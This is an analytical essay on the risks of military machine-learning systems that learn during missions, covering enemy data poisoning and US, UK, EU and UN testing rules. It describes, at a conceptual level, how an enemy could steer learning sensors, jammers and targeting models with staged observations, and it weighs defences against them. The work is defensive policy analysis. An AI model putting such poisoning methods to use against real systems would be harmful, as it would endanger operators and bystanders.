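Bounds on a model's weights become less useful as the model grows. If a linear classifier has d features, each between −1 and +1, and the software stops any weight from moving more than δ from its approved value, an object's score can change by at most dδ. With 10 features and δ = 0.05, that is 0.5, so an object that scored 3 at approval will always keep its label if the cutoff is 0. With 1,000 features it is 50, and an object with the same score has no such guarantee. The problem is worse in neural networks, because each layer can magnify the changes in the one before. Engineers can easily limit a network's parameters, but they will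 struggle to prove how much its outputs can still change.

The second condition also needs a requirement that someone can write as a formula, such as "raise an alert for every track below 1,700 metres". Nobody can write "recognise every enemy launcher" as a formula, because nobody has an exact definition of what a launcher looks like to a camera, so testers have to go back to testing with examples.

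### Approvals that expire, and repeated tests

If there is no permanent limit on how far the enemy can shift what a system has learned, a temporary limit may be enough. Each accepted track moves the height sensor's average by at most 100 metres if new tracks have a weight of 1/10, and by at most 5 metres if the weight is 1/200. A test with a margin of 300 metres therefore stays valid for three accepted tracks in the first case and 60 in the second. The approval has to expire after a set number of accepted tracks, not days, because the enemy can send more tracks in a day.

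When the approval expires, the defender can repeat the earlier tests. Such regression testing is routine for software that is released a few times a year. A camera network that adapts to every batch of 200 frames, at 25 frames a second, changes 10,800 times a day. If the test suite takes ten minutes, it can check only one version in 75. The designers could make the system wait for the result before adapting again, but it would then adapt at most 144 times a day.

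Automatic testing also gives the enemy repeated attempts. If the suite stops 95% of harmful updates and the attempts are independent, the enemy has a better than even chance of getting at least one of 14 updates through. The suite should compare each version with the approved one, because a slow drift can pass every time if each version is compared only with the last, as the weekly rises of 5% did in the network study by Rubinstein and colleagues.

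### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It predates any public rule on weapons that train themselves, and its rules and definitions never use the words "machine learning". They refer to "AI capabilities" and "algorithms". Four of its provisions could still apply to a system that has learned something new:

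| What has changed | What the directive requires | Does in-mission learning count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, after initial operational testing | "Appropriate" verification and testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse | On a plain reading, yes |
| An operating state is new or revised | Additional testing tailored to that state | Depends on what a "state" includes |
| The state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states | Possibly new operational tests of the whole system | Also depends on that |
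| Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved | A new review by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | Unclear if the system changes in small steps |

The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how the first three apply. The first is worded broadly: "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E", meaning verification, validation, testing and evaluation. It makes no exception for changes that the system makes to itself. Read strictly, it would require some testing after every update, and few systems could then learn during a mission.

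The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A model's parameters are a vector that reflects its status, so they may count as an operating state. If they do, every update creates a new state that may need its own tests. However, the drafters may have meant modes such as searching, tracking and firing. Learning changes what makes the system switch between modes, but not the modes themselves. For example, after the enemy has taught the height sensor to ignore an aircraft at 1,950 metres, the sensor still has the same two responses, alert and no alert.

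The senior review has a similar gap. Officials could argue that the algorithm hasn't changed because the update rule is the one they approved, or that each update is too small to make the weapon "substantially differ". But "expected adversarial countermeasures" can also trigger a new review. If intelligence officers learned that an enemy was staging scenes for a particular weapon, that could be a reason to review it even if nobody had touched the software.

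Some of the systems that would gain most from learning don't need the senior review. Crew-supervised weapons that defend a manned base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as they select only materiel targets. So are some non-lethal weapons used against equipment, which might include a jammer. A sensor that only watches and reports isn't a weapon, so the directive may not apply to it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

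The directive accounts for deliberate enemy action. Weapons have to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and those that use AI have to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Its definition of a failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Before fielding, officials also have to verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's "data inputs". These passages deal with an enemy who deceives or breaks into a weapon, but none describes an enemy who manipulates the data the weapon learns from.

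Testers must also confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement favours retraining between missions, in which people make a change quickly and then test it. Rapid reprogramming would also speed up the repair of a poisoned system once someone had noticed the problem.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, with a review every year after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without rewriting them. The 90 days ended in early September, but no updated text appeared to be public by late November, so the 2023 wording is still the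 one to go by.

The memorandum may bear on learning systems. The software reseller Carahsoft summarises one of its aims as making sure that neither suppliers nor enemies can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system in the field unless the government knows and agrees. Taken literally, this covers the drone at 2,100 metres, because its operators modified a fielded sensor without the government's knowledge. The aim was probably directed at suppliers and hackers. Contract terms that bind suppliers can't stop an enemy from flying past a sensor.

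### The manual that names data poisoning

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Operational tests examine whether a system works in realistic use, and live fire tests examine whether it survives attack and does enough damage to its targets. The live fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Plans for both must also allow for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning" that could push a system outside its expected limits.

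The manual defines data poisoning as manipulation of the data used "in training, validation, or testing". When a system learns in the field, whatever its sensors record is training data, so a flight the enemy stages to mislead the system fits the definition. A test team could easily read the definition more narrowly, as tampering with stored files, and never test the system against decoy flights.

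Several passages would help people who test systems that learn during a mission. Test plans must make clear "when, how, and how often models are trained", including any training during the tests themselves, and must identify the regression tests this training requires. When testing the whole system, testers must describe any unexpected behaviour as it "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data it operates within". The programme manager must have a strategy to reduce the harm that data from the field could do to the model. Test organisations must support monitoring after fielding, with the ability to "revert to prior versions or safer modes if problematic performance occurs".

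Other passages in the manual fit a model that has finished training. Developers and testers use one group of test data "when intended learning is complete", but a system that learns during missions never reaches that point. The manual lists testing the learning algorithm by itself among the things a test "may include", so a programme can skip it. According to the manual, the same training data can also produce different models in different runs, so testers of a learning rule would need to repeat each simulated campaign several times.

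Its biggest gap is reinforcement learning, which it excludes along with generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, so it covers the radar classifier retrained between missions. It probably doesn't cover a jammer that learns from its own results, even though the enemy controls most of what the jammer learns from. It probably doesn't cover an agent that runs on a language model either. Testers don't yet have methods for such systems, but the exclusion doesn't prohibit anyone from fielding them.

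In 2025 the Pentagon added guidebooks on developmental testing, the engineering tests that come before operational testing. They only advise programme staff, so they can't impose requirements where the manual has none.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials who were building AI tools and weapons, some of them still at an early stage. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The office that helps to teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common the problem is, but if nobody monitors a model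 as it drifts, nobody will step in when an enemy is steering it.

### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

Approval is also getting faster for counter-drone systems, which the height sensor represents. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get these systems to units sooner, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November. According to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". When one service has cleared a configuration or test result, others facing the same threat must use that paperwork to speed up their own approvals.

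This makes sense for a frozen model, because every copy is the same. Two learning sensors start out the same, but after a month in different sectors they have different averages and perhaps different blind spots, so reviewers can learn little about one by testing the other. It is as uncertain here as under the directive whether a learned change counts as "material", and a reviewer with a deadline has an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

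The memorandum also lets officials grant interim or time-limited approvals while the full documentation is still being prepared, if tests point to low or manageable risk. Such approvals would suit learning systems, and making them expire after a set number of updates would be a small change. Hegseth's case for speed also has some force. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system, and a base without a working counter-drone system is in danger even from drones that use no deception.

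### British and aviation rules

Britain's rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, sums up the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Such oversight works best on actions the operator can see. Someone who supervises every alert from the height sensor can stop a wrong engagement, but can't see an aircraft that triggers no alert. To protect against poisoning, oversight would also have to cover the system's updates. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" doesn't specify whether it does, or mention an enemy.

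The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that learn before approval and stay frozen afterwards. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European industry bodies that are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, started from the same restriction. EASA does ask applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, including deliberate attack. But armed forces won't find a method in its guidance for approving a system that learns in flight, even though civil aviation has some of the most developed safety rules of any industry.

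The comparison is somewhat unfair to armed forces, because a frozen military model goes out of date as the enemy adapts. An airliner can manage with a frozen model partly because clouds and runways don't change in response to it.

### The UN talks and the question of predictability

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form.

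The conference adopted no limit on self-learning because it adopted no rules for weapons. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Any limit on weapons that change in use would now have to come from the next two years of talks.

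The arguments around the conference were mainly about predictability, human control and accountability. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks the difficulty of predicting and limiting the effects of these weapons challenges the rules that protect civilians. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which its 2021 position described as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

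A system that can learn without limit would have trouble meeting that standard, because nobody who activates it can know what it will have learned by the time it fires. A system with a proven limit on what learning can change might meet it. Its commander couldn't predict each decision in the cases where learning makes a difference, but would know for certain how the system behaves in all other cases.

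However, a predictable system can still be easy for an enemy to manipulate. The height sensor uses two lines of simple arithmetic, and its next average can be predicted exactly from the next track. This predictability lets the enemy steer it precisely. A ban on unpredictable weapons could permit such a system but prohibit a neural network that an enemy would find much harder to steer.

The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The control test comes closer to addressing the problem, because an enemy that chooses what a weapon learns partly controls it. A treaty that used this test would still need to specify whose control it required, since the enemy's drone operators are also human.

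## How much the threat counts against learning during missions

One simple response to these risks would be to forbid learning during missions. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The enemy produces much of the data that a system observes during a mission.
2. The system can't reliably tell staged changes from genuine ones.
3. Its updates take effect before anyone checks them.
4. A bad update can have grave consequences, and the same failure can repeat across a fleet.

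Therefore, military systems should not learn during missions.

The first premise is true of most battlefield sensors, but less so of one that mainly monitors civil traffic. Hu and Duan's proof supports the second premise for some kinds of staged change, although flight plans or another independent source can sometimes expose the staging. The third is true only if nobody reviews updates, and whether the fourth is true depends on what the system does.

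Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a system that doesn't learn would do better against the same enemy. Armed forces already accept equipment that an enemy can defeat, so showing that an enemy can manipulate a learning system isn't enough. RAND's 2022 study of attacks on AI compares the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the US military adopted technology it knew an adversary could counter.

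### Who makes the argument

Few writers state every premise of the argument that enemy manipulation counts against learning during missions. France's Defence Ethics Committee comes closest in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). It warned that a system learning during a mission could develop "unexpected and unwanted behaviour" unless people control what it learns. It recommended keeping machine learning "for off-line use" so that people retain control over the data and the changes to the system. But its formal guideline only asks for clear conditions on learning during a mission.

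The committee is mainly concerned with command, and it rejects weapons that can change their own rules of operation because they would break the chain of command. It mentions poisoning separately, in a list of ways to attack machine learning. The committee would therefore have reason to object to in-mission learning even if no enemy ever tried to manipulate what the weapons learned.

Eckersley (2018) went much further in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. He advised armed forces to avoid any machine learning exposed to an adversary's input until researchers understand the attacks and can defend against them. He also wanted to keep it away from target selection and fire control. His advice covers frozen models too, because an enemy can also fool those.

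Technical and military writers tend to accept part of the case against learning during missions, but propose something milder than a ban. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, state that more adaptable classifiers are more open to manipulation. They were discussing software that detects cyberattacks, and they still expect weapons to need to adapt, because designers can't foresee every situation. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, argue that operators can't be sure what a system has learned, and recommend continuous testing and a manual override for systems that adapt in use. Kurtz (2025), in *AI Hacking*, warns that false rewards can teach a system harmful behaviour, and recommends data checks and red teams, which test a system by attacking it.

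An article for the U.S. Naval Institute calls learning from examples the technology's "Achilles' heel", but it is about corrupted training datasets. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate. This conclusion would also apply to systems that do not learn during missions.

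Rules for autonomous weapons may have missed the question because their drafters were thinking of older machines. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), governance models for these weapons typically assumed systems that follow fixed rules and don't adapt.

### Frozen models can fail too

Karen Zita Haigh, an engineer who co-wrote a textbook on AI in electronic warfare, makes the fullest case for learning during missions. She writes about cognitive systems, which are jammers, radios and radars that learn from their own actions. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) argues that surprises are normal in the radio spectrum and that a rare radar mode may kill a crew before anyone has observed it several times. In Shephard's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum dominance*,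 she says that unfamiliar transmitters can be lethal in under a minute. She adds in a lecture abstract that electronic warfare is too fast to wait for learning after the mission or for human supervision.

RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* supports part of this. It says that US Air Force systems that use the spectrum must be quickly reprogrammable to stay competitive, and it studies how to reprogram them in flight. It also describes a continuing role for the organisation that reprograms them now.

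Haigh's argument is strongest where a frozen system has no useful response, but a system can often adapt without learning. In an interview for JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), she describes a drone swarm whose commander expects to lose 10% of the drones but doesn't know which ones. The surviving drones have to divide the tasks again, and a fixed planning program can do this because only the situation has changed, not the model.

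An enemy can also study a frozen model while it stays the same. *A Research Agenda* (2019) describes an attacker who tries random inputs until the model makes a mistake, then repeats that input, which can raise the error rate to 100%. If a model misclassifies 1% of inputs, the attacker finds a mistake after about 100 attempts on average and can use it until someone replaces the model. As a defence, the paper proposes models that change during use.

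An enemy may not need to probe the fielded system. Feldman and colleagues point out that an enemy can download a public model and search it offline for inputs that cause errors, and that adapting such a model to a new task changes only a small part of it. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that an enemy can also use its own AI for the search.

Learning helps a system stop repeating a mistake only if the system gets evidence of the mistake. A jammer may detect that the enemy's radio is still working and switch to another technique. A sensor that mistakes a vehicle for clutter gets no such feedback, and if it trains on its own labels, each missed vehicle makes it more likely to miss the next one. A frozen model would repeat the mistake without becoming more prone to it.

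Defenders can also vary a system without having it learn from data the enemy can manipulate. Suppose they approve five models and each unit picks one at random before a mission. If the models make different mistakes, an input that fools one of them would work in about one mission in five. Models trained on similar data share some mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. Feldman and colleagues recommend building diverse models for the same task and regularly rebuilding them.

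The frozen-model reply therefore refutes the claim that freezing a system makes it safe, but it doesn't show that the replacement should learn from whatever the enemy shows it.

### Retraining draws on the same data

An army that freezes its models during missions will still want to retrain them on what they recorded, and the recordings contain the same decoys, feigned habits and false signals. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison a network detector that updated only once a week. If the first two premises were enough to rule out learning during missions, they would also rule out any learning from combat data. Eckersley might accept that conclusion, but few armed forces would.

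The third premise makes the difference. Before issuing a new version, people can compare one sector's data with another's and wait for better evidence. A strike that looked successful on Monday may turn out on Thursday to have hit a wooden decoy launcher, but a system that updated on Monday has already learned from it as a success. Waiting helps only if someone corrects the label on that strike.

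Retraining is worse in one respect, because a mistake that gets past the reviewers reaches every unit. Suppose an army has 100 sensors, and its reviewers stop 90% of poisoned updates. Each poisoned update then has a 10% chance of affecting all 100 sensors, or ten on average. If the sensors instead learn separately, the enemy has to poison them one at a time. Poisoning ten would match that average, but the other 90 would still work. The part of the fourth premise about fleets therefore counts mainly against shared updates, whether units share them during a mission or receive them afterwards.

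The benefit of review also depends on how thorough it is. Lockheed Martin says that producing a new file of radar parameters now takes hours instead of weeks, and faster retraining leaves less time for contrary evidence to arrive. An update that a unit proposed during a mission and held until an analyst approved it would be safer than one that an automatic test approved in ten minutes back at base. The argument is therefore against unreviewed updates, which are hardest to avoid when systems learn during missions.

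### How much the attacker has to know

Published attacks often assume more knowledge than an enemy would have. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, compares poisoning, which alters the training data, with evasion, which alters the target, on a simple classifier that separates two groups of points. In 10,000 simulated trials, an attacker trying to get a chosen target misclassified had to move a single training point about 165 times as far, on average, as it would have had to move the target itself. Poisoning also cut the classifier's accuracy to 77.5% of its previous level, which a tester would probably notice.

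Strom gave his main attacker full knowledge of the training data and algorithm. An attacker who knew only the distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage. These results suggest that an enemy able to evade a system will usually do so rather than manipulate what it learns, and evasion also works against models that don't learn during missions.

However, Strom's attacker could change only one training point. An enemy in the field can supply many points that each look normal, as in the slow-drift attack on the height sensor. For that attack, the enemy needs to know only roughly where the edge of the band is and how fast it moves. Faking a habit takes even less technical knowledge. So the enemy's ignorance of a system protects a complicated image network much better than it protects a running average or a count of past raids.

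*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many attacks studied by researchers aren't worth defending against for the average organisation, partly because evidence of real attacks is limited. But an army's opponent has a professional interest in deceiving it, may capture its equipment and can keep trying for years. The paper's argument is a good reason not to expect poisoning everywhere, though a poor basis for approving a system that will face the same enemy for a whole war, because the defender won't know when the enemy has learned enough to poison it.

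### Confining what a system can learn

Haigh proposes a way for a neural network to learn quickly without exposing the whole network to enemy data. Engineers train the network before the mission, then freeze all of it except the final layer, which continues to learn in the field. That layer turns the network's measurements of an object into probabilities for each category.

This makes it easier to prove a limit on what the enemy can change. Capping how far each weight can move works well for a small linear classifier, and the final layer is close to one. The earlier layers, which could magnify a change, stay fixed. If the final layer takes 20 inputs, each between −1 and +1, and no weight can move by more than 0.05, then no score can change by more than 1. If scores above 0 count as threats, an object that scored 3 will still be classified as a threat whatever the enemy stages.

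The limit does not protect the classification of an object that scored 0.5, so the enemy may still be able to make the system treat it as harmless. The frozen part also keeps any weaknesses that an enemy found by studying it offline, so the system has some of the faults of both designs.

Haigh also wants systems that learn from a single observation, which is hard to reconcile with a tight limit. If one genuine observation can change how a system treats a radar, so can a staged one that looks the same. Haigh suggests combining data with scientific knowledge, which would help a system reject physically impossible observations. But that would not catch a radar transmitting in an unusual mode to mislead a jammer, because the signal is real.

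A designer could let the system add a category after a single observation without changing existing ones. An aircraft would then treat a new radar mode as dangerous and respond to known radars as before. The enemy could still invent modes to distract the aircraft, but couldn't use them to teach it that a known missile radar is harmless.

Haigh recommends testing the learning process instead of the model it produces, and moving towards full learning in small steps. She accepts that no system is foolproof against an adversary, and told JED that the best protection is diverse data. Diverse data collected before a mission can make a model harder to fool, but it helps less if the model then learns from a single enemy in one area.

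### Erasing what a system has learned

A reset after each mission makes the enemy start again. How much this helps depends on how many observations the system makes between resets. A jammer that makes several choices a second can learn a false lesson in the first hour of a three-hour sortie, which leaves the enemy two hours to exploit it before the reset. A sensor that sees 20 tracks a day sees only two or three in three hours, so the enemy can teach it little, but the sensor can't learn much about real changes either.

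Resetting after each mission also suits only systems whose missions end. An air-defence sensor may stay on watch for months, so the defender has to choose how often to reset it.

If a poisoned system fires at the wrong vehicle, resetting its parameters afterwards can only prevent later errors. And if the mission's recordings go into the next training set, the next approved version may learn the behavior the enemy induced. Resetting is therefore a convincing reply when a system does little harm within a single mission and its designers worry mainly about damage that accumulates.

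### When learning is worth the risk

These replies leave a comparison between two risks. Let p be the chance that something changes during a mission that a frozen model can't handle, and G the loss that learning would then prevent. Let q be the chance that the enemy successfully poisons the system during that mission, and H the extra loss if it does. Learning is worth it on average if

p G > q H

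or, put differently, if q is below pG/H. With invented numbers, the limits differ widely between uses:

| What the system learns | Chance that learning is needed (p) | Loss it prevents (G) | Loss from poisoning (H) | Learning pays if poisoning succeeds in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jammer's settings | 30% | 10 | 10 | 30% of missions |
| A navigation model | 20% | 5 | 20 | 5% of missions |
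| What counts as a target | 5% | 10 | 500 | 0.1% of missions |

Public sources contain no field estimate of q for any of these uses. The laboratory studies measure how often an attack succeeds once it has begun, and usually leave out the chance that an enemy would discover the system, try the attack and exploit it in time. The value of p is also uncertain, because Haigh argues in public material that surprise is common but does not report there how often learning saved a mission. An informative trial would test frozen, retrained and learning versions of one system against the same human opponents, who could stage observations as they liked and would not know which version they faced.

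The probability q isn't fixed and may rise with H, because an enemy will try hardest where success would do the most damage. Averages hide the danger of one decisive failure, because an enemy may wait until an assault to exploit a blind spot. Disrupting military AI could also threaten stability between states, though RAND's 2026 study found little research on this risk.

Since H varies so much, a single rule for all learning would be either too strict or too loose. In the agenda for a course on cognitive electronic warfare, Haigh (2026) likewise makes the tolerance for risk determine how much assurance a system needs. The same four questions help to estimate the risk in each case:

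| | Jammer's settings | Navigation model | What counts as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the data? | Mostly the enemy, through its own radios and radars | Both sides: the enemy can fake satellite signals but not the vehicle's internal sensors | Mostly the enemy, through its vehicles and decoys |
| How fast do errors show? | In seconds, unless the enemy feigns the result | In minutes, if there is an independent position fix | After a strike, or never if the system ignores a target |
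| Can people undo the change? | Yes, by a reset | Yes, though the vehicle may be lost | The model, yes; an attack, no |
| What is the harm? | Failed jamming, and possibly a lost aircraft | A lost vehicle, or a weapon in the wrong place | Dead civilians or friendly troops, or a missed attack |

### Adjusting a jammer

The enemy has more control over a jammer's data than over almost any other kind of data. But the case for banning learning during missions is weak when the jammer meets a transmitter that nobody has seen before, because a jammer that can't learn may have no effective response. One that learns from manipulated data may then do no worse.

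Learning is riskier against a familiar transmitter, because the jammer's tested library may already contain a technique that works. The enemy could teach the jammer to stop using that technique by pretending a few hundred times that it had failed. The designers could require the jammer to use the library for known transmitters and let it learn only against unknown ones. An enemy might disguise a known radar as a new one to keep the jammer from using the library, so the jammer should still try the library's techniques first against transmitters that seem new.

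The argument supports limits on learning during missions for both ground jammers and jammers that protect aircraft, but the limits should be stricter for aircraft. If a ground jammer settles on a weak technique, the enemy's radios work better for a while, whereas the same mistake on an aircraft may kill the crew before anyone notices. However, the aircraft's crew also has the most to lose from a system that can't respond to a new threat, and public evidence can't show which danger is greater.

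### Updating a navigation model

At a panel discussion in Washington, which Shephard reported, Haigh said that many people are too inclined to rule out AI decisions in the field. She counts the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a vehicle's position and other quantities, as machine learning. In its simplest form it works like the height sensor:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

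The weight K varies with the uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement. It equals P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement. If the prediction is accurate to about 10 metres and a satellite fix to about 5, K is 100/125, or 0.8, so a false fix 10 metres from the predicted position moves the estimate by 8 metres. If the prediction is accurate to 1 metre, the same fix moves the estimate by only about 0.4 metres.

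Estimating a position is hardly the kind of learning that worries critics, because each new fix can correct the last. But the filters that do this often also estimate the errors of the vehicle's own sensors, and a false estimate of those errors can outlast the false signal that caused it. Suppose an enemy's satellite signals cause a drone to estimate that its accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high. If the drone then loses satellite signals and relies on that correction, its position will be about 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes (½ × 0.01 × 600²).

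The drone's designers can limit this well because they can measure the accelerometer in a laboratory, where the enemy has no influence. If the accelerometer's error never exceeds 0.001 in either direction, the software can be set to reject any larger correction. In the worst case, the true error is 0.001 one way and the enemy teaches the software a correction of 0.001 the wrong way, which puts the drone 360 metres off. A camera that recognises landmarks gives another check, although smoke or altered landmarks may spoil it.

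The case for banning learning during missions is weakest for navigation, though the threat of manipulation still supports limits. The case is stronger if "navigation" includes learning which roads are safe, since the enemy can influence what the system learns by choosing where to ambush convoys, or if a weapon uses the learned position to choose where to strike.

### Changing what counts as a target

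A system that learns to recognise targets during a mission meets all four premises. The enemy chooses how its vehicles look and can place decoys among them. There is often no prompt evidence that the system was wrong, and a strike cannot be undone. If units share updates, several may make the same mistake within minutes.

A partial rule might let such a system narrow its definition of a target during a mission but never widen it. This would prevent the enemy from teaching a drone that hunts vehicles to attack civilian lorries. The enemy could still teach it to ignore tanks, which would be a military loss but wouldn't kill bystanders. The rule works less well for a system that defends a base against drones, because the enemy wants that system to narrow its definition and ignore attacking drones. Widening the definition might help the base but endanger civil aircraft, so neither change is safe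 without review.

The French committee's concern about command also applies most directly to learning during missions. The committee holds that only the chain of command should have authority to change the targets of a mission in progress. If a system's updates change which objects it attacks, they change the targets without an order, even if the operators never edit the target list.

Commanders can get some of the flexibility without letting systems learn during missions. Feldman and colleagues describe how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares packages of behaviour for the Aegis combat system before each deployment, and the captain activates them when needed. A targeting system could likewise flag an unfamiliar vehicle and ask an operator what to do, while its model stays frozen. It would respond more slowly, and it would fail if it lost its data link or if targets appeared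 faster than people could judge them. A commander who expects that could hold back the weapon or restrict it to targets it can recognise without learning. For targeting, the argument supports a ban on unreviewed learning, at least until someone shows that poisoning succeeds as rarely as the comparison of risks requires.
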